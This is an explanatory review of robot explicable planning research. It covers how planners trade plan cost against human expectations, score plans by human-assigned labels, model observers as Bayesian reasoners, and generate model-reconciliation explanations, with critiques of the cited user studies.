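# Inexplicable robot plans: the tradeoff between plan optimality and human explicability

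## Why an optimal plan can baffle the person watching

Automated planning is the branch of artificial intelligence in which a program takes a description of a task and searches for a sequence of actions that completes it, ideally the most efficient one. The basic search does not consider anyone watching. Explicable planning looks for plans that a robot can carry out and that are also close to what the people around it expect. When the most efficient plan differs from the expected one, the robot has to give up some efficiency to be understood.

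Zhang, Sreedharan and colleagues brought the idea of explicability to task planning in their 2017 paper, *Plan Explicability and Predictability for Robot Task Planning*. They illustrate the problem with a robot told to darken a room that is too bright. It can adjust the blinds, switch off the lights, or stand at the window and block the sun. Standing at the window may well use the least battery, since the robot only has to roll to one spot and stop, but people would expect one of the other two. The robot is working correctly, because it has the right goal and reaches it with the least battery use. Zhang and colleagues attribute the confusion to people's partial and often inaccurate understanding of other agents. They warn that this confusion adds to the mental load of people nearby and may put them at risk.

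### What makes a plan optimal

*Explainable Human-AI Interaction* (Sreedharan, Kulkarni and Kambhampati, 2024) describes the standard planning model, which starts with statements that can be true or false, such as "the robot is at the window" or "the blinds are open". A state is the set of statements that are true at one moment, and actions turn one state into another. Each action has preconditions, which must hold before the robot can perform it, and effects, which are the statements it makes true or false. For example, closing the blinds might require that the robot is at the window and that the blinds are open. Afterwards, "the blinds are open" is false and "the room is dark" is true. The model also includes a starting state, a goal and a cost for every action.

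A plan is a sequence of actions. It is valid if each action's preconditions hold when its turn comes and the final state satisfies the goal. Its cost is the sum of its actions' costs, and it is optimal if no valid plan has a lower cost. A plan is therefore optimal only relative to a model, and if one cost changes or one precondition is removed, another plan may become optimal. A goal also usually fixes a few statements and leaves the rest open, so the goal "the room is dark" can be satisfied with a robot parked in front of the glass.

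### The second model

The person watching also has a model of the robot, the observer's model, which covers what the robot can do, what it knows, what it wants and what its actions cost. This differs from the models of people that robots already used to stay out of people's way. *Plan Explanations as Model Reconciliation* (2018) treats the robot's behaviour as inexplicable to the observer if the plan that is optimal in the robot's model costs more in the observer's model than the best plan the observer could come up with.

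A robot cannot plan with the observer's model alone, because that model may produce plans the robot cannot execute. *Plan Explanations as Model Reconciliation* therefore requires a plan that the robot can execute and whose cost in the observer's model is close to the lowest possible there. In a restaurant example from Sreedharan and colleagues, a robot waiter carries food from the kitchen to two booths. Customers expect it to cut between two tables, but it cannot pass there and has to go round.

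The waiter's customers are wrong about its abilities. People can also misjudge how much effort an action takes. In a block-stacking task that Zhang and colleagues built, some blocks were heavy and hard for the robot to lift, though they looked exactly like the light ones. A longer plan that left a heavy block in place therefore took the robot less effort but looked wasteful to anyone watching. A robot and a person may also disagree about the state of the world. In search and rescue, they may start from the same model, but the robot's sensors then pick up things its human partner has not seen. Finally, the robot may have goals that nobody mentioned. Zhang and colleagues simulated a rover with extra places to visit, unknown to its partner, and its detours contributed nothing to the goal that the partner knew about.

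*Explicability?*, a taxonomy of this research by Chakraborti, Kulkarni and colleagues (2018), adds a mismatch that involves no false belief. A person and a planning program can agree on every fact and still expect different plans, because the program can search through far more combinations. Almost all of the related work the taxonomy reviewed assumed "perfectly rational (super-)humans".

The darkened room does not clearly fall under any one of these. The person may never have thought of using the robot's body as a blind, may not know that the robot is saving battery, or may have wanted the room to stay dark after the robot left. The right fix depends on the explanation, which cannot be identified from the behaviour alone.

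### What it costs to meet expectations

Zhang and colleagues turn the conflict into a single quantity for the robot to minimise:

cost(plan) + α × distance(plan, expected plan)

The cost comes from the robot's model. The distance measures how far the plan is from the one the observer expects, and α sets how much that distance counts. Here is the darkened room example with invented numbers. They assume that people expect the blinds most, find the light switch nearly as natural, and do not expect the robot to stand at the window.

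| Plan | Cost | Distance | Total at α = 1 | Total at α = 5 | Total at α = 12 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stand at the window | 2 | 1 | 3 | 7 | 14 |
| Switch off the light | 4 | 0.2 | 4.2 | 5 | 6.4 |
| Close the blinds | 6 | 0 | 6 | 6 | 6 |

At α = 1 the robot blocks the window. The choice changes to the light switch at α = 2.5, where both plans total 4.5, and to the blinds at α = 10. Each threshold is the extra cost divided by the distance saved. Choosing the switch over the window adds 2 units of cost and removes 0.8 of distance, which gives 2.5. Choosing the blinds over the switch adds another 2 units but removes only 0.2, so the last bit of conformity requires a much higher α.

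The formula doesn't determine α, the weight that trades battery use against surprise, so somebody has to choose it. Two extreme rules avoid that choice. *Designing Environments Conducive to Interpretable Robot Behavior* (2020) defines the explicable plan as the lowest-cost plan among those that minimise inexplicability, so expectations always come first. *A Bayesian Account of Measures of Interpretability in Human-AI Interaction* (Sreedharan, Kulkarni and colleagues, 2020) mentions the opposite rule as an option, in which the robot considers only plans that are optimal in its own model and picks the one that best fits expectations. The robot gives up no optimality under this rule, but the rule helps only if the robot's optimal plans include a reasonably familiar one.

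There is no tradeoff when an expected plan is also optimal for the robot, because that plan has the lowest cost and zero distance, so it is the best choice at every α. If the room had motorised blinds that the robot could close by radio for 1 unit, the puzzle would disappear. Changing the surroundings can also change what the observer expects. In the restaurant, two barriers would lead customers to expect the route that the robot has to take. Sreedharan and colleagues note that whether the barriers are worth building depends on how the cost of building them compares with the cost of continuing to puzzle customers. The other main remedy is explanation, which corrects the observer's model without changing the plan.

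The distance term has a problem too, because a plan can share more actions with the expected plan and still make less sense to a person. One simple measure from the same book is one minus the fraction of distinct actions that two plans share. Suppose the expected plan is "go to the window, close the blinds". The plan "go to the window, stand still" shares one of three distinct actions with it, so its distance is two thirds. The plan "go to the switch, press it" is more sensible but shares none, so its distance is 1. This mismatch is a good reason to fit the distance to people's own judgements.

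### Explicable, predictable, legible

Writers have used the terms explicability, predictability and legibility inconsistently, but Chakraborti and colleagues distinguish them. Explicability is how closely a plan matches what an observer who knows the goal expects. Predictability is how far the robot's behaviour so far narrows down the ways it might finish, again for an observer who knows the goal. Legibility is how far the behaviour narrows down the goal itself for an observer who does not know it.

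If a robot is told to darken a room, closing the blinds and switching off the light are both explicable. Neither is predictable before the robot moves, because the person cannot tell which it will do. Once it turns towards the switch, the person can easily predict the rest. Legibility matters to a visitor who did not hear the instruction and cannot tell whether a robot rolling towards the window is about to close it, clean it or look out for a delivery.

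A plan can also be predictable without being explicable. Chakraborti and colleagues describe a robot on a grid that takes a roundabout route to its goal because its protruding arm might hit a wall. An observer who does not know about the arm finds the route odd, but after the first few steps can still see exactly where it leads.

Earlier research on robot motion defined these terms differently. Dragan and Srinivasa (2014), in *Integrating human observer inferences into robot motion planning*, call motion predictable if it matches what an observer would expect given the goal, which is very nearly what the taxonomy calls explicable. They call motion legible if it lets the observer infer the goal quickly and confidently. When two objects stand side by side, a hand that reaches straight for one is predictable, but for a while the observer can't tell which object it is reaching for. A hand that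 swings wide, away from the wrong object, is more legible but less predictable. Experiments by Dragan, Lee and Srinivasa (2013), in *Legibility and Predictability of Robot Motion*, confirmed that the two properties can conflict.

Zhang and colleagues then used "predictability" for how easily a person can tell which subtask comes next, and likened it to what motion researchers call legibility. Chakraborti and colleagues found this usage "somewhat confusing". They also objected that the 2017 paper counts an action as explicable when people can attach a subtask to it, because someone may well see what each action is for without having expected the plan as a whole.

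*Toward Trustworthy Physical AI for Human Interaction* (Pagliarani, Stölzle and colleagues, 2026) still defines predictability in the older sense, as agreement with what people expect for a known goal.

| | Fits expectations, goal known | Shows what comes next | Reveals an unknown goal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dragan and Srinivasa | predictability | no separate term | legibility |
| Zhang and colleagues | explicability | predictability | outside their setting |
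| Chakraborti and colleagues | explicability | predictability | legibility |
| Pagliarani and colleagues | predictability | no separate term | legibility |

*Controlling Intent Expressiveness in Robot Motion with Diffusion Models* (2025) equates the most predictable path with the lowest-cost one. That is reasonable for a reaching arm, because people generally expect short paths. But it assumes that the robot and the observer count costs in the same way. If they did, the darkened room could never puzzle anyone, because the optimal plan would always be the expected one. Pagliarani and colleagues call the assumption "convenient but restrictive". For household or factory tasks it is much worse than that, because it rules out the difference in costs that makes an optimal plan baffling.

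### An observer who may be wrong

The taxonomy separates the terms, but they still assume different observers. Legibility assumes an observer who is weighing several goals the robot might have, while explicability, as earlier work defined it, assumes one with a single fixed model of the robot. Sreedharan and colleagues use the same observer for all three terms, a Bayesian reasoner who holds several possible models of the robot and updates their probabilities as it acts. The observer also holds one further hypothesis, which represents not understanding the robot. This hypothesis gives every possible behaviour equal probability, as if the robot acted at random, and the observer initially considers it unlikely.

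Explicability is the total belief the observer still has in the ordinary models after watching the robot. Legibility is the observer's belief in the robot's true goal or another true feature of its model. Predictability is the probability the observer assigns to what the robot actually does next.

Some more invented numbers illustrate the first of these. Suppose an observer starts with 95% belief that the robot is an ordinary room-darkening robot and 5% that it is the unknown one. The ordinary robot would close the blinds with probability 0.60, use the switch with probability 0.39 and stand at the window with probability 0.01. The unknown robot would do each with probability one third. If the robot closes the blinds, the observer's belief in the ordinary robot rises to about 97% by Bayes' rule. If it stands at the window, that belief falls to about 36%, and the observer now mostly thinks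 that something is going on that they do not understand.

*A Unifying Bayesian Formulation of Measures of Interpretability in Human-AI Interaction*, by Sreedharan, Kulkarni and colleagues, shows that the earlier definitions are special cases of its own. When the observer has one ordinary model besides the unknown one and judges only complete plans, explicability reduces to closeness to the expected plan. If the observer instead rules out the unknown robot, and the remaining models differ only in their goals, the formulation reduces to legibility as motion researchers define it.

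If we assume that observers never think the robot is broken or up to something else, the robot could take an absurdly long detour to signal its goal, so long as the detour would be even more absurd for any other goal. Real observers can draw those conclusions. Dragan and Srinivasa had already found this problem with robot motion. Some exaggeration helped people read the robot's intent, but beyond a threshold it confused them and lowered their confidence.

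Sreedharan and colleagues tested this with online participants and an office robot that might be fetching coffee or mail. In one map, the robot took a strange route that ruled out the mail, which is strong evidence for coffee under the older definition. Of the 30 people whose answers the researchers kept, 27 said the robot was fetching neither. With a more natural route, 28 of 31 correctly named the coffee. The difference is large, but the instructions had told people that the robot might have other tasks, and the researchers had added a plant and a bin to the scene to make that believable. The result suggests that a robot cannot rely on strange behaviour to signal its goal when people have other explanations available.

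A second study tested the Bayesian account's prediction that a detour surprises people more when the map offers more good alternatives, even if the detour is equally long. Twenty-two participants rated their surprise at 8.2 out of 10 on the map with more alternatives and 7.6 on the other. The difference matches the prediction and is just statistically significant (p = 0.04), but this is weak evidence because the sample was small and the study used only one pair of maps. If the result holds, explicability cannot depend only on a plan's distance from one expected plan, because the same detour would look stranger in a building with more good routes.

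## Learning what people expect: block towers, cars and a delivery robot

To trade a plan's cost against surprise, a robot has to estimate how surprising the plan will be before carrying it out. That depends on the observer's model, which the robot cannot inspect directly. Zhang and colleagues estimated surprise without reconstructing that model. They asked people what each action in a plan seemed to be for, trained a program to predict the answers for new plans, and used its predictions in place of the distance term in their weighted objective. The method rests on an idea from psychology that people make sense of behaviour by seeing tasks in it, such as seeing a series of arm movements as "picking up the cup".

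### Scoring a plan by its labels

Each planning domain has a short list of task labels. A person watches a plan one action at a time and gives each action the label of the task it seems to serve. An action can have several labels or none, and an action with none counts as inexplicable. The explicability score is the share of actions that have a label:

explicability = actions with a label ÷ all actions

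Zhang and colleagues illustrate this with a rover on a grid of nine squares. The observer knows that the rover has to put a resource into a storage area and observe two marked squares. The labels are "collect", "store" and "observe".

| Action | What the observer thinks | Label |
|---|---|---|
| Drive to a square with a resource | This was expected | collect |
| Load the resource | This was expected, and storing it should come next | collect |
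| Drive to a square away from the storage area | This is a surprise, but a marked square lies that way | observe |
| Drive back again | There is no apparent reason for this | none |

Three of these four actions have a label, so the score so far is 3/4. The third action gets full credit even though the observer had expected something else, the weakness Chakraborti and colleagues objected to.

For the predictability score, the observer also guesses, before the rover moves and after each action, which task will come next. Scored on its own, this stretch gets 1/5 because only the first guess, that the rover would collect something, is correct.

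### Guessing the labels and using them

A conditional random field, a statistical model for labelling sequences, predicts the labels. For each step, it receives the name of the action and the facts that hold afterwards, such as where the rover and the resources are. It scores how well each possible label fits those facts and how well neighbouring labels fit each other. It then calculates the probability of a complete set of labels by multiplying these scores and dividing by a constant, so that the probabilities of all possible sets add up to one. Training adjusts the scores until the labels that people chose become probable.

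Zhang and colleagues used the simplest version, which connects each label only to its neighbours, so the model retains little information about what the rover did earlier. The facts about the current state partly make up for this. For example, they distinguish a rover that arrives at a square without a load from one that returns there with one.

A robot can use the trained model to choose among finished plans by labelling each one and picking the plan with the best score. Zhang and colleagues also built the model into FastForward, or FF, a planner that estimates how far each state is from the goal. FF makes this estimate by solving an easier problem in which actions never make anything false. The resulting plan may not work in reality, but it is quick to find.

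At each step, the modified planner evaluates every possible next state. It joins the actions taken so far to FF's rough plan for the remaining steps, labels the whole sequence, and combines the predicted scores with the cost estimate. If the best next state improves on the best value found so far, the planner keeps only that state. Otherwise it keeps them all and searches further. It stops at the first plan that reaches the goal, so that plan may not have the lowest total of cost and distance.

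### Rovers with hidden errands

The first tests used simulated rovers on a 4 × 4 grid, and each rover had errands that the observer didn't know about. The tests used a rule instead of human labellers. The rule labelled an action only if it shortened the remaining plan for the goal the observer knew.

After training on 1,000 plans, the model generally predicted scores for new plans that were between 50% and 150% of the true score. For a true score of 0.6, that is a prediction between 0.3 and 0.9. This range is wide, but it did not widen much when the rovers had up to six hidden errands, twice the maximum in training.

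A planner can use inaccurate scores if they rank plans roughly correctly. Zhang and colleagues therefore had the model pick from sets of 20 plans that shared the same public goal. Its picks were significantly more explicable than random ones, except when the rovers had only one hidden errand. But random picking is a weak baseline. The 20 plans also served different hidden errands, so the model may have been choosing rovers whose errands happened to lie on the way, and was not finding a clearer way to run the same errands.

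The modified planner gives better evidence, because it had to solve the same problems as ordinary FF. Its plans scored significantly higher in every trial. Zhang and colleagues put the extra cost at "about 10%", but the average plan lengths they report imply less:

| Trial | Steps, ordinary FF | Steps, modified FF | Extra steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 21.9 | 23.5 | 7.3% |
| 2 | 24.0 | 26.3 | 9.6% |
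| 3 | 24.1 | 25.2 | 4.6% |
| 4 | 23.9 | 24.0 | 0.4% |
| 5 | 22.1 | 23.4 | 5.9% |
| 6 | 22.4 | 25.0 | 11.6% |

The average is about 6.5%. These lengths come from the runs targeting predictability, and the paper gives none for the runs targeting explicability. The trials included only problems where ordinary FF's plan had a predicted explicability below 0.85, so there was always room for improvement.

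### Building towers

Zhang and colleagues then tested people's reactions to a physical robot that built towers from heavy and light blocks that only the robot could tell apart. Suppose a heavy block stands beside a stack of two light ones, and the goal is a tower of three. Someone who thinks all the blocks weigh the same expects the robot to lift the single block onto the stack, which takes one move. If lifting the heavy block costs 5 and lifting a light one costs 1, the robot's best plan is to move the two light blocks onto the heavy one, for a total cost of 2, but the observer sees it take apart a nearly finished stack.

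The training set had 23 problems, all with three-block towers. Swapping the names of the blocks turned these into about 15,000 examples but added no new situations. The optimal plan differed from the most explicable one in only four of the 23 problems, so the model had very few cases from which to learn what confuses people.

For the test, the researchers made eight new problems with towers of three to five blocks, and included only cases where an inexplicable plan was likely. Thirteen people recruited on campus watched videos of two plans for each problem, one from a cost-optimal planner and one from the modified FF planner. They labelled 97.3% of the actions in the modified planner's plans as explicable, against 77.8% in the optimal plans. They also rated how comprehensible each plan was overall, giving the modified planner's plans an average of 9.65 out of 10 and the optimal plans 6.92.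 Both differences were statistically significant (p < 0.001).

The study shows that the method can help a lot when the optimal plan looks odd, but not how often that happens, because the researchers chose problems where it does. The paper also doesn't report how far the clearer plans were from optimal. The only task label was "building tower", so participants were judging whether each action helped to build the tower, which is much simpler than sorting a household robot's actions into several tasks. The researchers did not test predictability with people, though they expected similar results because explicability and predictability scores are correlated.

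The overall ratings give the score some support. They agreed reasonably well with the share of labelled actions, so counting labels seems to capture part of what people mean when they call a plan comprehensible.

### How a plan could score too well

Because the score is the share of actions that people can label, a robot could raise it by padding the plan. A plan with four actions, one of them puzzling, scores 3/4. Adding four actions that people can label raises the score to 7/8, although the puzzling action remains and the plan is twice as long.

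Zhang and colleagues noticed this problem and argued that people label an action in its context, so they are unlikely to keep finding purposes for redundant actions. The rule in the rover simulation supports this argument for the simplest kind of padding. A rover that drives one square out of its way and back usually adds one unlabelled and one labelled action, which lowers any score above 1/2. The argument is less convincing for the learned model, which has little memory of earlier steps. A planner that searches for high predicted scores may find padding that the model fails to recognise.

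A plan that nobody would want can also score well if its purpose is obvious. In an earlier draft of the paper, Zhang and colleagues imagined a robot that darkens a room by breaking the light bulbs. If "darken the room" is one of the labels, people could attach it to every action, and the plan would score 1.

### Writing the observer's model down

In *Explicability as Minimizing Distance from Expected Behavior*, Kulkarni, Zha and colleagues (2016) compared the robot's plan with the plans people expect. They did this by writing the observer's model in the same planning language as the robot's own. The expected plans are the optimal plans in the observer's model, and the robot measures how far its plan is from the closest of them.

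Their example is a robot on a grid with a glass floor, which is harder for it to cross than people realise. People expect a direct path of four moves, but the robot's cheapest path goes round the glass in six. Kulkarni and colleagues measure the difference in three ways:

- **Actions:** The paths have seven distinct moves between them and share three, so the distance is 4/7.
- **Causal links:** A causal link connects two consecutive actions when one makes true something that the next one needs. Here, each move puts the robot in the square where its next move starts. The paths share one of seven links, so the distance is 6/7.
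- **States:** This measure compares the robot's position step by step. The positions match at the first step and differ at the next two, and the longer path has two further positions with nothing to compare them to. Four mismatches out of five give a distance of 4/5.

The state measure helps with the light switch and blinds problem. The two plans share no actions, but both end with a dark room, so the measure counts them as partly alike.

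None of the three distances measures how much people mind each kind of difference. Kulkarni and colleagues therefore asked people to mark each action in a set of plans as explicable or not. They then trained a random forest, which averages the predictions of many decision trees, to predict a plan's share of explicable actions from its three distances. The random forest accounted for 90% of the variation in this share for a simulated car and 75% for a delivery robot. Ridge regression, which uses a weighted sum of the distances, accounted for 54% and 31%.

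The paper does not mention a held-out set, so the higher figures may only show how well the forest fits the ratings it was trained on. A random split of the car data would not fully solve this, because four people rated each plan and the same plan could be in both the training and test sets. Sreedharan and colleagues also point out that nobody knows which expected plan a person has in mind, so the closest one is only a stand-in.

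The planner then searches for plans with better predicted scores, up to a fixed limit on cost. After it finds a plan, it keeps collecting better ones until it runs out of options within the limit, because a later action can raise or lower the score of everything before it. Sreedharan and colleagues give the example of a car that turns left and parks, which looks normal until the car switches on its left indicator.

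### Cars and a delivery robot

To build the observer's model for the car, Kulkarni and colleagues gave 20 licensed drivers a questionnaire about how an autonomous car should behave. They used the majority answers and left out two questions on which the drivers were divided. The model therefore describes what most of these drivers expected, and could be wrong about any one of them.

Ten people then judged plans for 13 new problems and scored the explicable plan higher than the optimal plan on all 13. If either plan were equally likely to score higher, this would happen by chance about 1 time in 8,000. That figure assumes the results are independent, which they may not be because the same ten people judged every problem. The explicable plan was less efficient than the optimal plan on seven problems and equally efficient on six.

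Changing lanes shows how a plan can become clearer without becoming less optimal. The car needs three sideways moves and one action to switch on the indicator. People find the plan normal if the car signals first, but inexplicable if it signals after changing lanes. Both plans use the same actions, so they are equally optimal, and an ordinary planner might pick the clearer one only by chance. Action distance ignores order, so it is zero between these two plans, and the planner needs another measure to distinguish them.

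The delivery robot carried drinks, parcels and electronic devices on a tray. The optimal plan was often to take a drink and a device together, but people preferred separate trips because the drink might spill. Nine people judged plans for eight problems and gave the explicable plans higher scores. Some plans in which the robot stacked cups on top of devices got the lowest scores. *Explicable Planning as Minimizing Distance from Expected Behavior* (Kulkarni, Zha and colleagues, 2019), a short account of the same work, reports that none of the explicable delivery plans was optimal.

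People were right that a spilled drink could ruin a device, a risk the robot's action costs ignored, whereas in the block tower study they were mistaken about the weights and the robot did extra work to match their expectations. The delivery robot's extra trips sacrifice optimality for explicability only if its model is correct. If the model leaves out the cost of a ruined device, the "optimal" plan was not the best one, and the robot corrected it by following people's expectations.

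### Learning without labels or a written model

Labels and questionnaires take work to prepare for every new task. *Explicable Policy Search* (Gong and Zhang, 2022) instead showed people two short clips of an agent's behaviour and asked only which one they expected more. From the answers, the agent learns a surrogate reward, a number for each action in each situation that is higher when people expect the behaviour more. It then looks for behaviour that does well on a weighted sum of its ordinary reward and the surrogate, where the designers choose the weight. The method also works when actions have uncertain results and movement is continuous, which the earlier planners could not handle.

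Gong and Zhang tested it in a simulation where the observer wrongly believed that ice was dangerous for the agent and sand was easy. The agent crossed the ice, against the observer's expectation, when the sand could trap it. When the sand was only slower, the agent took the sandy route that the observer expected.

They also ran a study of driving in sleet, in which the car ahead suddenly slows down. Of 14 people who helped train the system, 12 expected braking to work as well as on a dry road. An agent trained only on people's expectations braked and came dangerously close to the car in front, while one trained only on the ordinary reward changed lanes at once. The combined agent braked first and then changed lanes. Eleven new participants rated it 7.6 out of 10 on average, against 5.9 for the agent that only braked and 5.0 for the one that only steered. The differences among the three were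 significant (p = 0.037), but the study tested a single scenario with few raters. Hanni, Zhang and Montaño (2025) later added safety requirements to this approach.

The surrogate reward is easier to learn than a full model because it combines what people believe about the world with what they want the agent to do. The agent can learn that people expect it to brake without learning that they are wrong about the road. It can then choose a plan, but it can't tell people what they have misunderstood.

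Researchers might be able to ask a language model instead of people. In *Theory of Mind abilities of Large Language Models in Human-Robot Interaction*, Verma, Bhambri and Kambhampati (2024) asked GPT-4 and GPT-3.5 whether a human observer would find a robot's behaviour explicable. The models did very well on plain descriptions, but their answers became unreliable when the researchers added irrelevant details. Both models date from 2023, so the result is weak evidence about current ones, but adding irrelevant details is still a useful test for any automated judge.

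All the planners described so far assume that people's expectations stay the same while they watch. *Generating Active Explicable Plans in Human-Robot Teaming* (Hanni and Zhang, 2021) drops that assumption. Its planner keeps a set of models the observer might hold, predicts how each action will change the observer's belief in them, and judges the next action by the updated beliefs.

They tested the new planner with a taxi that had to collect four guests, where distant guests paid double. Participants thought at first that traffic was light, but the taxi had the correct information that it was heavy. Each of three groups of 20 people saw a different schedule. The optimal schedule earned 5.2 but left people with mixed views about the traffic. The schedule that best fitted their first belief collected only distant guests, lost 2.4, and encouraged people to keep thinking that traffic was light.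 The new planner's schedule collected one distant guest and then three nearby ones. It earned 4.2, and the people who saw it came to realise that traffic was heavy.

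## Explaining the plan instead of changing it: the Fetch robot and the search-and-rescue study

The taxi gave up some of its earnings so that people could work out from its schedule that traffic was heavy. A robot that can communicate could tell them directly and keep its optimal plan. Chakraborti, Sreedharan, Zhang and Kambhampati turned this idea into a planning method in *Plan Explanations as Model Reconciliation* (2017). In model reconciliation, the robot corrects the observer's model until the robot's plan is optimal in that model.

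An explanation here is a set of corrections to the observer's model. Each correction adds or removes one item, such as a precondition, an effect or a fact about the starting state. Every correction must agree with the robot's own model, which rules out deliberately false explanations.

### Tucking the arm

The example is Fetch, a wheeled robot that has to tuck in its arm and lower its torso before it moves, or it may topple over. Its plan for carrying a block to another spot is to pick up the block, tuck its arm, move, and put the block down. Tucking the arm also lowers the torso, so the robot needs no other preparation before moving.

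The person watching thinks that the robot can move without preparation and that tucking the arm leaves the torso where it is, so tucking seems like a wasted step. Their model differs from the robot's in three ways, which gives eight possible combinations of corrections. The table shows the result of each combination when all actions are weighted equally.

| What the person has learned | Preparation they expect | The robot's plan in their model |
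|---|---|---|
| Nothing | none | wasteful |
| Moving needs a tucked arm | tuck | optimal |
| Moving needs a lowered torso | crouch | would fail |
| Tucking lowers the torso | none | wasteful |
| Moving needs a tucked arm and a lowered torso | tuck and crouch | would fail |
| Moving needs a tucked arm; tucking lowers the torso | tuck | optimal |
| Moving needs a lowered torso; tucking lowers the torso | tuck or crouch | optimal |
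| All three | tuck | optimal |

An explanation is complete if it makes the robot's plan optimal in the corrected model, and concise if it contains few corrections. The single correction "moving needs a tucked arm" is the minimally complete explanation because no shorter explanation is complete.

The person can become confused again, though, even if everything they have learned is true. Suppose they later learn that moving also needs a lowered torso. They still believe that tucking leaves the torso up, so they now expect the robot to tuck and then crouch. The robot's plan, which made sense before, now looks as if it will fail.

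A monotonic explanation avoids this because the plan stays optimal whatever other true corrections the person learns later. The smallest one for Fetch tells the person that moving needs a lowered torso and that tucking the arm lowers it. The table shows that the first correction could be replaced equally well by the fact that moving needs a tucked arm. A robot may therefore have several minimally monotonic explanations, some of which leave out the correction that was sufficient on its own.

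### Searching through possible models

To find a minimally complete explanation, the planner starts from the observer's model and tries the corrections one at a time. After each, it finds an optimal plan in the corrected model and checks whether the robot's plan is also optimal there. If no single correction is enough, it tries pairs, then sets of three, and so on. It prioritizes corrections to actions in the robot's plan or in the plan the observer expects, because correcting an unrelated action cannot change how those two plans compare.

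The search for a monotonic explanation works in the opposite direction, starting from the robot's model, where the person has every correction, and removing corrections. If removing a set of corrections means the plan no longer looks optimal to the person, the planner can skip every larger set that includes it. For Fetch, the explanation must include "tucking lowers the torso" and at least one of the other two corrections. Ten differences give 1,024 possible models, and on four block-stacking problems this rule cut the number the planner had to examine to between 32 and 128.

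Chakraborti and his co-authors tested both searches by randomly deleting preconditions and effects from the observer's model. With ten differences, minimally complete explanations needed two or three corrections in block-stacking problems and one or two in rover problems. They report that in some domains these explanations were about 20% as long as the full list of differences. But in a logistics domain with five differences, minimally complete explanations still needed four or five corrections.

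The search can also be slow. On one block-stacking problem it took 18 seconds with three differences, 109 with five, 600 with seven and 6,850 (nearly two hours) with ten. Each extra difference doubles the number of possible models, and the planner must solve a new planning problem for each one it examines. Replacing the full optimality check with less demanding tests sped up the search, but on two logistics problems the faster version returned three corrections where a complete explanation needed five.

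### Choosing the plan and the explanation together

Model reconciliation keeps the robot's plan fixed, however much there is to explain. Chakraborti, Sreedharan and Kambhampati (2017), in *Balancing Explicability and Explanations*, introduced a planner called MEGA that chooses the plan and its explanation together. The plan has to work for the robot and be optimal in the observer's model after the corrections. Among the combinations that meet both conditions, MEGA minimises:

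explanation length + α × extra plan cost

The length is the number of corrections. The extra cost is how much more the plan costs than the robot's optimal plan under the robot's own model.

This α has the opposite effect to the one in Zhang and colleagues' formula. It multiplies the robot's extra cost, so a high value shifts the choice toward the robot's own optimal plan and a longer explanation.

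In one example, a robot has to photograph a spot inside a damaged building while a commander outside follows it on an old map. Rubble blocks the route the commander expects. The robot's optimal route uses two passages that the collapse opened up, so it has to report both passages and the blockage. Clearing rubble from a different corridor would take more work but leave only the blockage to report. MEGA chooses this plan when α is low. The plan still needs one correction because the robot can't follow the commander's route, and planners that only look for explicable plans can't provide that correction.

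MEGA searches through models as before. For each set of corrections, it finds the plans that are optimal in the corrected model and picks the one closest to optimal for the robot. It stops when it reaches a model in which one of the robot's own optimal plans is also optimal. Since α matters only when MEGA adds up the totals, a designer can change it without repeating the search.

The researchers tried this out on a set of rescue maps. The robot's optimal plans cost 5.5 on average and needed 2.5 corrections. Balanced plans, which give up some optimality to shorten the explanation, cost 8.5 and needed one. Explicable plans needed none but cost 16. If these averages described a single task, the totals would be:

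| Plan | Corrections | Extra cost | Total at α = 0.1 | Total at α = 0.3 | Total at α = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Explicable | 0 | 10.5 | 1.05 | 3.15 | 10.5 |
| Balanced | 1 | 3 | 1.3 | 1.9 | 4 |
| Robot's optimal | 2.5 | 0 | 2.5 | 2.5 | 2.5 |

The robot would switch from the explicable plan to the balanced one at an α of about 0.13, and to its own optimal plan at 0.5. These numbers are only illustrative, because the switch points would vary between maps and each average comes from a different set of cases.

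The formula also covers only one task. If the robot does the same job ten times and the person remembers the corrections, following the person's expectations adds the extra plan cost ten times, while an explanation is needed only once. This has the same effect as multiplying α by ten, so a robot that should follow expectations on a single errand may do better to explain itself if the errand is routine.

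### The search-and-rescue study

Twenty-seven people played the commander in a computer game. Each saw 12 maps with a proposed robot plan and had to decide whether the plan was optimal, knowing that their map might be out of date. Players earned 50 points for a correct answer, lost 20 for a wrong one, and lost 5 for requesting an explanation, so they had a reason to ask only when they were unsure.

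Participants asked for explanations less often when the plan was explicable, meaning optimal on their own map, but they still asked about a third of the time. Balanced plans leave the robot with less to explain, but they prompted about as many requests as the robot's own optimal plans. This makes sense, since a balanced plan still looks suboptimal until the person hears the correction.

This comparison is based on little data. In the published version, *Balancing Explicability and Explanations in Human-Aware Planning* (2019), the request rates come from two maps and 54 responses. Only 13 of those responses were for explicable plans and 12 for balanced ones, so a third of the explicable group is about four responses. The 2017 version reported the same finding for 382 cases, including 40 explicable and 25 balanced plans. Neither version explains the figure of 382, which is more than the 324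 plans that 27 people with 12 maps each could have judged.

A second paper, *Plan Explanations as Model Reconciliation: An Empirical Study*, looks at whether the explanations worked. It reports the same number of players, age range and average costs as the first, so it appears to describe the same experiment rather than a replication. When players asked about one of the robot's optimal plans, the game randomly gave them a minimally complete explanation, the full list of differences, or only the differences that involved actions in the plan. Most then judged the plan correctly, and most said the explanations were helpful and easy to understand. But no comparison group played without explanations, so the study can't show how much the explanations improved players' judgement.

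The same paper reports a separate study in which people explained the plans. Twenty-two participants each played the robot for 12 plans and marked up a teammate's outdated map to show that the plan was correct and optimal. Twelve participants had no limit on how much they could mark, and they mostly marked every difference between the maps. The other ten were told to use as little information as they needed, and most of their explanations were minimally complete.

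This is good evidence that people can produce minimal explanations when communication is limited, but weaker evidence that they naturally explain plans by correcting models, because the instructions told them to correct the map. Many participants also added written notes. Some compared the plan with particular alternatives or added up the costs, and some left out facts that the teammate could work out by watching. For example, a teammate who sees the robot drive through a corridor doesn't need to be told that the corridor is clear.

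Sreedharan, Chakraborti and colleagues (2019) built this last idea into a planner in *Expectation-Aware Planning*. The planner treats each explanation as an action with a cost, and ordinary actions can also correct the observer's model when the observer sees them. In their rescue example, an ordinary move costs 10. If each explanation costs 1, the robot takes its optimal route and gives two corrections. If each explanation costs 100, the robot goes through a door the commander believes is locked. Opening the door shows that it was unlocked, so the robot only has to explain why it isn't taking the route the commander prefers.

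The new planner also fixes a weakness in the version of MEGA that the researchers ran. To save time, that version looks at only one optimal plan in each corrected model, so it can miss the best balanced plan. The new planner avoids this problem and is often faster. Within the time limit, it solved all 15 test problems in an elevator domain, while the older method solved one. In a robot gripper domain, the older method solved six problems and the new planner solved five.

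### When the robot does not know what the person believes

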